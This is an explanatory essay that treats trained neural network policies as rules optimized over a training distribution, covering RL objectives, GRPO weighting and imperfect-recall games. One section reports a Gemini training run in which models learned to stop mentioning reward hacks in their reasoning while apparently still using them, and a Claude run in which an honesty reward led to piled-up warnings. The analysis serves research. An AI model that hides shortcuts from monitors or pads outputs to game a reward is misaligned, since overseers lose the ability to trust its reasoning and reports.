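# Reading a trained neural network policy as a rule chosen over its training distribution

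## What it means to call a trained network a rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. When a network controls something, such as a robot arm or a chatbot's replies, it acts as a policy, which maps what the system observes to an action or to the probabilities of possible actions. Training changes the weights in many small steps so that the outputs score better on some measure. Once training stops, the weights usually stay fixed, so the system applies the same policy to every situation it encounters afterwards.

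Training uses a single set of weights to raise an average over thousands or billions of occasions, so it is more natural to read the trained system as a rule for a whole class of situations than as a series of separate choices. The rule can be excellent for the class as a whole and still do badly in one situation. People often explain each output as though the system had compared its options on that occasion and taken the best, but the way training works gives little direct support for that explanation.

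### The quantity that training raises

The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, defines a policy as a mapping from observations to probabilities over outputs. The trained network and the procedure for picking an output from its raw numbers together determine this mapping. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the output is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model produces less likely tokens, therefore changes the policy even though the weights stay the same. If the sampling procedure is fixed, the weights alone determine the policy.

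A scenario is one situation the policy may face, including the facts it cannot observe. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a scenario is usually an episode, which is one run of interaction from a starting point to an end, such as a game or a conversation. After each step the environment returns a number, the reward, and the episode's score is the sum of the rewards, often with later ones counting for less. In supervised learning, where the designers supply the right answers in advance, a scenario is a pair, such as a photograph and its label. The network receives only the photograph, and a loss function measures how far its answer is from the label.

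Both kinds of training share one objective:

J(θ) = E_{s∼D} [ score(π_θ, s) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π_θ for the policy they produce, and s for a scenario. D is the training distribution, which consists of the scenarios used in training and the weight each one carries in the objective. E is the expected value, which is the sum of the scores across scenarios, each multiplied by its scenario's weight. The two kinds of training differ only in the expression inside the brackets.

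- Reinforcement learning: score(π_θ, s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones.
- Supervised learning: score(π_θ, s) = −loss(π_θ(x), y), where x is the input and y the label.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards when the starting state comes from a given distribution. One of his examples is a video game that generates a random new level for each episode, so the policy has to handle a family of related levels. Economists already use the word "rule" for a policy chosen this way. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a central bank that learns an interest-rate rule by maximizing a measure of welfare over simulated histories of the economy.

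The support of D is the set of scenarios with more than zero weight. A scenario outside the support adds nothing to J, so two policies that differ only there have the same J.

In each training step, the software runs the policy on a batch of scenarios, estimates whether nudging each weight up or down would raise the average score, and adjusts the weights accordingly. As Turner notes, such an update generally affects how the network behaves in all situations, including ones outside the batch. When raising a weight would improve the score in one scenario but reduce it in another, the outcome depends on how much each scenario counts in D and how much the change affects its score. The trained policy is therefore a compromise among scenarios, at least where their scores depend on the same weights in conflicting ways.

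### Acts and rules

The vocabulary for calling a trained network a rule comes from economics. The game theorist Robert Aumann distinguished two kinds of rationality in *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality* (2008) and summarized the distinction in *Rule Rationality* (2017). An act-rational person chooses the best act in each situation, while a rule-rational person follows, for each kind of situation, a rule that is best on the whole, though it may sometimes fail.

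Aumann's main example is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and collaborators first ran in the early 1980s. Two strangers in separate rooms have 100 marks to divide, and they interact only once. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer very little. By Aumann's account, most proposers offered 35 marks or more, and responders usually refused offers of 20.

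Refusing 20 marks is a bad act, but in a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann argued that it comes from a good rule, "don't let people kick you in the stomach". In ordinary life, other people hear when someone accepts insulting terms, and worse offers follow. People follow the rule through pride and the urge for revenge, which still operate in a laboratory where nobody will learn what the responder did.

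Some invented numbers show how the averaging works. Suppose that accepting a 20-mark offer in ordinary life brings 20 marks now and costs 50 later through lost reputation, a net loss of 30. In an anonymous one-off meeting, accepting brings 20 and costs nothing. Refusing brings zero in both settings. If 95 in 100 such offers come in ordinary life, the rule "always accept" averages 0.95 × (−30) + 0.05 × 20 = −27.5 marks, and the rule "always refuse" averages zero. Refusing stays ahead as long as ordinary life supplies more than 40 per cent of the cases. (A responder who could tell the settings apart would do better than either rule.)

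Aumann argues in *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) that behavioural rules usually serve people well but may serve them poorly in exceptional or contrived cases, because the rules are products of evolution, which works on the common case. He repeats the claim in *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour* (2025), where he contrasts contrived scenarios with naturally occurring ones.

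Another case in the Lindau lecture is even closer to a trained network. Around 1985 the entomologist Andreas Bertsch released young bees among artificial flowers and put nectar only in the blue ones. After some weeks he moved the nectar to the yellow ones, but the bees kept visiting blue flowers until they starved. Aumann's explanation is that bees can learn only early in life which flowers have nectar, which is good enough in a field, where flowers that gave nectar in the second week still give it in the fourth. A network with frozen weights likewise has a period of learning followed by fixed behaviour. Aumann's slides list the experiment as unpublished, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

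Ethics has the same contrast between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its benefit to society, and rule utilitarianism, which judges the general rule. Aumann traces the act version to Jeremy Bentham and credits the rule version to John Stuart Mill and John Harsanyi. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) write the rule version as a search for the policy with the highest expected value, and point out that the formula closely resembles reinforcement learning.

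Aumann is inconsistent about what makes a rule optimal, and the difference matters for networks. His slides call a rule optimal when no other rule gives a better result in most situations, but in the lecture he speaks of the average or total result. A rule that gains 1 point in each of 99 scenarios and loses 1,000 in the hundredth comes out ahead in most situations but averages about −9 points. Training optimizes the average, so the claim that selection works on the common case needs amending for networks. A rare scenario can also shape the policy if it affects the score enough.

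### How far the parallel with training carries

In this analogy, training corresponds to evolution and habit, the training distribution to ordinary life, and the policy to the rule. The anonymous laboratory corresponds to a scenario that had little or no weight in training.

AI researchers took this approach long before modern networks. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argued that designers should look for optimal programs instead of optimal actions. They defined a program's value as its expected utility over a set of environments with stated probabilities, which is J in other notation. Their reason was that computing the optimal action can take too long. For example, no chess program can find the ideal move every time under tournament time limits. But among all the programs that fit on a given computer, at least one has the best expected result against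 a given population of grandmasters, and designers can aim for that result.

Reading a network as a rule hardly depends on Aumann being right about people. A network follows one policy because training adjusts one set of weights and the deployed system runs on them. For people, Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, agree that rules of thumb save thought, but they study another benefit, commitment. In one of their examples, two players face, with equal probability, a game in which cheating pays and a similar game in which it does not. Players who treat each game on its merits can expect at most 5 points each. If each lumps the two games together and cooperates in both, and each can see that the other does so, they get 9 each. When opponents cannot observe the lumping, the advantage disappears and only act-rational equilibria remain. Commitment is a different explanation for why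 a person might turn down 20 marks.

The parallel is weaker in two places. First, nobody need have chosen the network's rule. A rule utilitarian deliberates about which rule to adopt, whereas engineers choose the score, the scenarios and the architecture, and an optimization procedure determines the rest, possibly falling short of the best available policy. Most of Aumann's own examples are also rules that nobody consciously chose. He presents two consciously adopted rules as exceptions, his colleague Reinhard Selten's habit of always carrying an umbrella and his own habit of fastening his seat belt for a drive round the block.

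The network also need not represent the rule or the score internally, even if its average score is high. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, whose design may or may not represent it explicitly. Likewise, the proud responder need not be thinking about reputation. Inferring what a network "wants" from what training maximized therefore requires separate evidence.

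Calling a rule "best" does not praise it or recommend it. Turner prefers "reinforcement-maximizing policy" to "optimal policy" because "optimal" makes a policy sound good and smart when it only maximizes whatever number training applied. Aumann likewise insists that he is describing people, not advising them, and he would advise the student in the experiment to take the 20 marks.

### What "rule" does not mean here

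A trained network's rule is its entire mapping from observations to actions. That mapping may have no summary shorter than the network itself, so one shouldn't expect to find the if-then sentence that the word "rule" suggests.

A rule in this sense can involve planning, not just reflexes. Turner's example is a policy that searches three moves ahead toward a goal it represents internally. This policy is still one mapping, since the weights determine how the search runs for each observation. The same is true of a language model that writes out pages of reasoning before it answers. A policy can also adapt during use. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy as a sequence of decision rules, each of which may take in the whole history of earlier states and actions, so a system that changes its approach after a failed attempt can be following one fixed policy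 throughout. If the weights change during use, however, each new set of weights is a new policy.

Every system with frozen weights is a mapping of some sort, so calling a trained network a rule is informative only if it adds a further claim. Here the further claim is that the mapping scores higher, averaged over the training distribution, than the alternatives the network could have expressed. This claim can be false, and it differs from the claim that each action is the best one available. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses the per-action standard, judging trained agents action by action in deployment from what it calls a "local and immediate" perspective. The student who refuses 20 marks fails the per-action standard but may well meet the one based on average score.

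### Three questions, and the order of work

Applying this reading to a particular network raises three questions. The first is whether training chose a rule at all, meaning that it compared whole policies by their average score and found one that scores near the top. The second is what the rule is best relative to. The third is what follows for the network's behaviour in deployment.

The middle question matters because "best" always needs a qualifier. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives a problem where the best policy with access to the full history averages 1, while the best policy that sees only the current state averages 0.5, so which policy is best depends on what information the network can use. Watching the network does not reveal the qualifier. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) shows that different rewards, different laws for how the environment responds,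 and different reference policies (the behaviour that some training methods penalize a network for leaving) can all share one optimal policy. A computer-using model might favour sending clicks in batches because batches lead to better outcomes, or merely because the reference policy already favoured them, and only the training record can distinguish these explanations.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a result that resembles Aumann's point in reverse, with the contrived setting coming first. In its mathematical model, selection in a sandbox favours a policy that always takes the task action. When that policy is deployed in an environment with people, it still takes the task action, even in situations where humans never reward it.

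Each step in reading a trained network as a rule depends on the ones before it. The first is to write down what training maximized, including the score and the weight of each scenario. The second is to derive the best rule for that objective and compare it with the best act in each situation. The third is to check how close the trained network comes to that rule, and whether it fits the particular scenarios it saw or the wider population they came from. The next step is to forecast how the network will behave in deployment, which is easier when deployment only changes how often familiar situations occur than when it brings situations that training gave no weight. Someone who can still retrain the network can then use the forecasts to choose training under which the rule holds in deployment.

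## Write down what training maximized

Applying the formula J(θ) = E_{s∼D} [ score(π_θ, s) ] to a particular network requires knowing which scenarios it was trained on, how much weight each one carried, and how training scored the policy's behaviour. A project's description is a good place to start, but it may cover only the dataset and the intended reward. The training code, settings and logs are better evidence, because the actual weights depend partly on a line or two of code in the update step, and the reward can contain terms that nobody meant to include.

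### The scenarios

In reinforcement learning, designers choose where an episode starts, and the policy's own acts help to produce everything after that. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, spell this out for language models that learn to solve maths problems. The first state is a question from a question set. Each later state is the question plus the tokens the model has written so far, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or uses up its budget. The objective therefore has an outer and an inner average:

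J(θ) = E_{s₀∼D₀} [ E_{τ∼π_θ} [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] ]

D₀ is the distribution of starting situations, and τ is the run that the policy produces from one of them. Changing the policy changes the runs but not D₀. If a game-playing policy stops opening a certain door, the rooms behind it no longer appear in training, even though the level is unchanged. A record of the scenarios should therefore include sample runs from training as well as the starting situations.

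The starting situation is the whole input, including the formatting. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, before any reinforcement learning. Given only the questions, it averaged 38.2 per cent on five maths benchmarks. When they wrapped the same questions in the template that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, it averaged 0.0 per cent. A description such as "trained on these 12,000 questions" is therefore incomplete without the template.

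Supervised learning has no later states to record. The philosopher Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that the examples in its training set come in no particular order. When the image classifier AlexNet mislabels a panda during training, the mistake doesn't affect which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, the learner's output affects its next input, and the measure of success covers the whole episode.

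An act that brings no immediate reward can therefore still be the right one. In Butlin's example, one act brings more reward immediately, while another leads to a state from which the system can reach a large reward. Q-learning estimates the total future reward from each act. It carries the value of the large reward back along the sequence one step at a time, until the second act has the higher estimate. Butlin uses the contrast with supervised learning to argue that reinforcement learners are agents and supervised systems are not. The rule reading doesn't depend on that conclusion. It relies only on the fact that supervised training scores single outputs on given inputs, while reinforcement learning scores whole runs.

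You can't tell which case applies just from the presence of a reward. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. It learns from rewards, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next, so it can't gain by giving up reward now to reach a better state later.

Imitation is a harder case, because training scores single outputs but the system then acts in episodes. Suppose engineers record a good driver and train a network to copy what the driver does. Training maximizes agreement with the driver in the situations the driver met. A good driver stays in the lane, so the recordings contain few cars halfway onto the verge. In use, the network's own steering determines what it sees next. One small error can take it to a state that the demonstrations never contained. Training never scored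 its behaviour there, so a second error becomes more likely.

Suppose the imitator makes a mistake in 1 per cent of the driver's situations and, in the worst case, never gets back on course after a mistake. Measured against the recordings, it gets 1 step in 100 wrong. When it drives by itself for 100 steps, it goes off course in 63 per cent of runs and gets an average of 37 steps wrong across all runs.

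A language model that has only been pretrained is in the imitator's position. It learned to continue text from a corpus. Butlin points out that its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs, but when people use it to write a long text, each output becomes part of the next input. The model is then continuing its own text. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that supervised fine-tuning takes its samples from a dataset, while reinforcement learning takes them from the model. Reinforcement learning gives weight to the states that the model's own habits lead to, including its mistakes.

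### The weights

The number of times a scenario appears in a dataset is a first guess at its weight. Filtering can reduce that weight to zero. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained their main model on questions of levels 3 to 5 from MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, so the two easiest levels had no weight. A curriculum changes the mix of scenarios during training, so D is not constant. Averaging the mix over the whole run probably gives later scenarios too little weight, since later updates can undo earlier ones.

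The update formula can change the weights too, and this is easier to miss. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has the model write a group of answers to each question. It then computes an "advantage" for each answer from the rewards R₁, R₂, … in the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, whereas subtracting the mean favours no question. Liu and colleagues point out that the rewards for these questions vary little, because nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so the standard deviation is small.

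When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is possible to work out how much more. Let p be the model's pass rate on a question and ∇p the change in the network's weights that raises p fastest. Plain averaging moves the weights along ∇p. With a large group, GRPO moves them along

∇p / √(p(1−p))

The multiplier 1/√(p(1−p)) is 2 for a question with a 50 per cent pass rate, about 4.6 at 5 or 95 per cent, and about 10 at 1 or 99 per cent. A question the model gets right 1 per cent of the time therefore counts about five times as much as one it gets right half the time.

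Small groups weaken the effect. With eight answers per question, the same calculation gives a question the policy answers correctly 5 per cent of the time 1.3 times the weight of one it answers correctly 50 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, the ratio is 1.4. The ratios are small because all eight answers to a very hard question are usually wrong, and when they are, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update. The group size belongs in the record, even if it was chosen to fit a computing budget, because it changes the weights.

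GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 per token if it has 1,000. Training therefore favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found the same bias in GRPO and in a method based on repeated supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong answers than when it trained on right ones alone.

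DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and many observers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions from the formula and trained again. Answers still grew longer as the reward rose, but they stopped growing once improvement slowed. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter, and accuracy did not drop. The formula seems to explain only part of the growth.

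The problem can be in the code even when it is not in the published formula. The formula for PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method, does not divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations and found that all five did. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

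### The way of averaging

Two training runs can use the same scenarios with the same weights and still favour different policies if they average different quantities. Suppose two types of task are equally common. Policy 1 succeeds on 95 per cent of the first type and 15 per cent of the second, while policy 2 succeeds on 50 per cent of each.

| Quantity averaged over the two task types | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Higher |
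|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, p | 0.55 | 0.50 | Policy 1 |
| Large-group GRPO, 2·arcsin √p | 1.74 | 1.57 | Policy 1 |
| Log-likelihood of success, ln p | −0.97 | −0.69 | Policy 2 |

The logarithm penalizes near-certain failure heavily: ln 0.15 is −1.90, whereas ln 0.95 is −0.05. Policy 1's weak task type costs it more than its strong one can make up. (The expression in the GRPO row is the function of p whose slope is the multiplier 1/√(p(1−p)). It raises the weight of very easy tasks as well as very hard ones, so it doesn't favour the even-handed policy here.)

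*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main objectives by their gradients. Maximizing the mean success rate moves the weights along ∇p for each task, where p is the success rate on that task, and maximizing the mean log-likelihood moves them along ∇p/p. For policy 1, the log-likelihood objective multiplies the weak task type's gradient by 6.7 and the strong one's by only 1.05.

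Usually the choice of average comes with the training method. Supervised classifiers and next-token predictors generally maximize log-likelihood, and reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards maximizes the success rate. Tajwar and colleagues argue that people use the success rate for maths and programming as a workaround, not because it is the better objective. The model has to sample a whole answer before anyone can check it, and this prevents direct maximization of the log-likelihood. Their own method approximates it through a series:

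ln p = −[ (1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + … ]

Here (1−p)^k is the probability that k separate attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps as many terms as there are sampled answers per question, by dividing by the number of successful answers instead of the total number. In the example above, two terms are enough to reverse the ranking, with −0.631 for policy 1 and −0.625 for policy 2. Extra samples in MaxRL can therefore change which policy is best, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only make the estimate less noisy.

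Tajwar and colleagues also ran a test in which they could maximize the log-likelihood exactly. They trained the same network to classify ImageNet photographs under each objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right class, made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 samples per image. Log-likelihood training improved steadily, and MaxRL stayed close to it when it had enough samples. A classifier that was always right would be best under both objectives. The way of averaging matters when the network can't always be right, and it also matters during training because it determines which tasks the updates concentrate on.

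### The score as applied

The score is the number that training used, including every penalty, time limit and bug. Even a simple score needs careful reading. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave an answer 1 if it contained the correct final result and 0 otherwise. Under that score, a lucky guess gets the same 1 as a proof, and a sound argument that is cut off before reaching the result gets 0.

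*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which the applied score differed from the intended one because a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). These figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

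These shortcuts are reward hacks, which earn the reward without doing the task as intended. During training, solution features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while hacking-related vocabulary became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

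The intended score was the task reward minus a penalty for taking shortcuts, but the applied score was closer to the task reward minus a penalty for shortcuts that showed in the reasoning. A policy can avoid the applied penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and if it only stops writing about them, it keeps whatever reward the shortcuts bring. The model did write less about shortcuts, as one would predict from the applied score. From the intended score, one would have predicted that it would take fewer of them.

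A comparable run supports this explanation, because the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning. This is still one small run, and the 26 per cent figure counts signs of hacking, not confirmed hacks. Nearly two thirds of the hacks still appeared in the reasoning at the end, so training had moved the policy towards the best rule for the applied score without reaching it.

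It also helps to record what the score leaves out. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from the same report in which Google states that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Such a statement helps with a forecast because it implies that training put no direct pressure on the model to get past those monitors. After the accident, one would want to check the statement against the logs.

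Faults in the score can be common even at a leading developer. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* reports that during the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, a reward for honesty led the model to pile up warnings and qualifications because these raised its score. Anthropic restored a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, and its review found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about real problems as false alarms.

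For a model with that history, a single formula for the score would be wrong for a noticeable share of the scenarios. The record needs an entry for each environment, with the dates of any corrections. It should also state which part of the output each term of the score applies to, since that detail went wrong at Google.

You can't tell from a complete list of terms which of them caused a given habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Methods like this could eventually replace some of the guesswork, but they need the list of terms first.

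### When there are several stages

So far we have assumed one training run with one objective. A typical language model goes through at least three training stages, each with its own scenarios and score.

| Stage | Where the inputs come from | What training averages |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A fixed body of text | Log-probability of the actual next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen prompts with example answers | Log-probability of the example's next token |
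| Reinforcement learning | Chosen prompts, then the model's own tokens | Reward minus penalties, with the update formula's weights |

Training in sequence doesn't assign a weight to each of the three objectives, so it gives no basis for treating the final model as the best rule for some mixture of them. The last stage starts from the network that the earlier stages produced and optimizes its own objective. If it ran long enough, it could override the earlier objectives wherever they conflicted with its own. In practice it stops well before that, at a point that depends on the step size and the number of steps.

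Sometimes the last stage's score does contain a trace of the earlier ones. In the classic recipe for learning from human feedback, as Lambert explains, the score is the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's output probabilities are from those of a reference model. The reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The best policy for that score has an exact form:

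π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward and π_ref the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer (reward 1) 10 per cent of the time and a bad answer (reward 0) 90 per cent of the time. The best policy then gives the good answer 23 per cent of the time with β = 1, and 86 per cent of the time with β = 0.25. So a model that usually gives the bad answer may be exactly the policy that maximizes its score. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the best policy does too, however high the reward.

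Other recipes mix the stages explicitly. OpenAI added a pretraining term to InstructGPT's reinforcement learning objective because performance on public language benchmarks had dropped. That objective combines two distributions, with a known coefficient setting their relative weight.

According to Lambert, several recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, train with no penalty for moving away from the reference model. The last stage's objective then has no term for the earlier stages, but they still influence the result. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to where it started. That tendency comes from how training searches for a policy, so it wouldn't appear in any statement of the objective.

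Each training stage should have a separate record that includes what connects it to the previous stage, such as the starting weights, any reference model and its coefficient, and any earlier data in the mix. Anyone who claims that the network follows the best rule should specify which stage they mean. For scenarios that had no weight in the last stage, the earlier objectives are often a better guide to the network's behaviour, although later updates may have changed that behaviour too, and the order of the stages can matter.

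## Compare the best rule with the best act in each situation

Once the score, the scenarios and their weights are specified for a training stage, one can work out which policy has the highest J. Often one can do this by finding the best act for each observation separately and combining the results. When this method works, "training chose a good rule" and "training chose good acts" describe the same behaviour, so calling the network a rule adds no predictions. The method can fail when the policy has to treat different situations alike, when it loses information it had earlier, or when the environment reacts to the policy itself as well as to its acts.

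### When the two agree

Take an episode with a single decision. The policy receives an observation o, takes an action a with probability π(a|o), and the episode ends. Let P(o) be the total weight of the scenarios that produce o, and let Q(o, a) be the average score of a across those scenarios. Then

J(π) = Σ_o P(o) Σ_a π(a|o) Q(o, a)

The inner sum is a weighted average of the scores available after o, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A policy that always takes the best act reaches this limit after every observation. A policy class is well-specified if it contains such a policy, and in that case

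max_π J(π) = Σ_o P(o) max_a Q(o, a)

The left side is the score of the best rule, and the right side is the average score from taking the best act in each situation. The weights P(o) affect how high J is but not which policy is best, because the best act after one observation doesn't depend on how common other observations are. The best rule can always be deterministic, since a mix of two acts scores no higher than the better one.

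For longer episodes, we apply the proof backwards from the last step. Let h be everything the policy has observed and done so far. At the last step, the proof holds with h in place of o. The scores of the best last acts then become the payoffs for the step before, and so on back to the start. "Best act" here means the best act assuming all later acts are best too. Q-learning estimates these scores from experience.

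The backward argument works only if the history h that the policy receives as input includes its own past acts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden fact s given h is proportional to the product of the prior probability of s, the probability of the observations given s and the acts, and the probability that the policy would take those acts after those observations. The last factor is the same for every s, because h already contains the acts and the observations that led to them. It therefore cancels, and the posterior over s doesn't depend on the policy.

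The agreement between the best rule and the best act covers only situations that the policy reaches with positive probability. Suppose one door gives a reward of 12 and another leads to a room where the policy can gain 10 or lose 5. The best rule takes the first door, and it scores 12 whatever its weights would make it do in the room. A policy can therefore be a best rule even if it would act badly in situations that its earlier acts prevent it from reaching.

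The act also has to be what training scored. Training on log-likelihood scores a next-token predictor's whole list of probabilities, not a token sampled from the list. If "heads" follows a certain text 70 per cent of the time and "tails" 30 per cent, the best act is to output those probabilities, and the model will then write "tails" in 30 per cent of its samples. Counting each "tails" as a failed guess would use a score that training didn't. A KL penalty likewise makes randomness part of the best policy, because it scores the probabilities as well as the answer.

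### Situations the policy treats alike

Suppose a policy must choose between "go" and "stop". In case A, which has weight 0.9, going pays 10. In case B, which has weight 0.1, going pays −20. Stopping always pays 0. A policy that responds to the difference goes in A, stops in B and averages 9. A policy that treats the cases alike has a single probability g of going, and its average is

J = g × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) = 7g

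The best it can do is always go, which earns 7 on average and loses 20 in every B.

In training, A simply outweighs B. Let g depend on one weight θ through the logistic function, g = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number into a probability. Then

dJ/dθ = 9g(1−g) − 2g(1−g) = 7g(1−g)

The 9 comes from A and the 2 from B. The policy learns to go because updates from A make going more likely, and their combined effect is four and a half times that of the updates from B, which make going less likely. The policy would also learn to go with any other weight on A above two thirds.

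Whether going is a bad act in B depends on why the policy treats the cases alike. If both produce the same observation, nobody who had only that observation could do better than going, which yields 7 on average. Going is then the best act as well as the best rule, and the proof still holds. The loss of 20 is regret relative to someone who knows the hidden fact. The best rule and the best act differ only if the observations differ but the network can't use the difference. In that case, stopping is the best act in B, but the best available rule is still to go.

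Even when a network's input distinguishes two cases, the network may be unable to choose a different act for each. Suppose the input is a temperature, case A consists of cold days and hot days, each with weight 0.45, and case B consists of mild days. A network with a single threshold can go on one side of it and stop on the other, but it can't go on both cold and hot days and stop on mild ones. Going only on cold days, or only on hot ones, averages 4.5. Always going averages 7, so it remains the best rule. With a second threshold, the network can stop only on mild days, which raises the best average to 9.

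The losses look identical in both cases, so an observer who finds a policy losing 20 in every B should check the input before drawing any conclusion. A bigger network would help with the temperatures but would do nothing for a policy whose input lacks the difference. (Aumann's responder seems closer to the temperature case, since he knows that he is in a laboratory and refuses the 20 marks anyway.)

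Designers sometimes merge situations on purpose to shrink very large games, such as poker, before solving them. As Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, the smaller game may then require the player to forget things it knew earlier. Forgetting weakens the proof more than merging does.

### Forgetting

The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver passes two identical exits and can't remember, at either one, whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. Since the exits look the same, his policy is just a probability p of continuing, with value

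V(p) = (1−p) × 0 + p(1−p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The value peaks at 4/3, when p = 2/3. Always leaving gets 0 and always continuing gets 1, so the best rule, which randomizes, is strictly better than either fixed act. With perfect recall, a randomized rule can't do strictly better than every deterministic one.

The proof fails because the probability of being at each exit now depends on the policy. The driver always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second with probability p. With p = 2/3, three in five of his visits are to the first exit. If he continues just this once and goes back to p = 2/3 afterwards, he can expect 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which averages 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving gets him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6. Neither act is better, but a driver who concluded that he might as well do the same thing every time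 would get 0 by always leaving or 1 by always continuing.

This balance is an instance of a general result. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues call a policy an equilibrium if no single deviation from it helps, assuming that the player follows the policy at every other moment. (The player weights the places he might be by how often the policy reaches them, as in the three-in-five calculation.) They proved that these equilibria are exactly the KKT points of V, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. At a KKT point, no small shift in the action probabilities would raise the value, judging by slopes alone. The driver's slope shows why the two coincide:

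V′(p) = 1 × [(4 − 3p) − 0] + p × [1 − 4] = 4 − 6p

Each bracket is the gain from continuing once instead of leaving at one of the two exits, and the number in front of it is the chance of reaching that exit. The slope for the whole rule is therefore the sum of the gains from single deviations, weighted by those chances. Gradient ascent stops where changing a single act would bring no expected gain.

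So gradient training adjusts a whole rule but may stop at any rule that passes an act-by-act check. The best rule always passes, but worse ones can pass too. Change the driver's payoffs to 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both:

V(p) = 1 − p + 2p², with slope 4p − 1

Always continuing is best, with a value of 2. But if p starts below 1/4, the slope is negative, and gradient ascent lowers p to 0, where the value is 1. At p = 0.1, a driver who continues at the first exit usually leaves at the second and gets nothing, so continuing at the first exit averages 0.2, while leaving there gives 1. Once p reaches 0, changing only the act at the first exit loses 1, and changing only the act at the second makes no difference because he never gets there. He can improve only by changing both together. The worst rule, p = 1/4, has a value of 0.875 and is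 also a KKT point because its slope is zero, but after any small change in p, gradient ascent would move away from it.

The result therefore depends on where training starts. A new network that continues half the time would reach 2, but one that continues only one time in ten after an earlier training stage would end at 1.

How often this happens in practice is partly an empirical question. With forgetting, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently on every problem. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built 61 test problems and ran several methods that use only slopes, each from 12 random starting points. They also ran a commercial solver that guarantees the best rule if it finishes, which it did only on the smaller problems. In their tabulated results, the slope-based methods matched the solver wherever it finished.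 On three randomly generated problems, however, the solver found a better rule before it ran out of time. On one of these, the solver's rule scored 1.00, while the best median score among the listed slope-based methods was 0.95.

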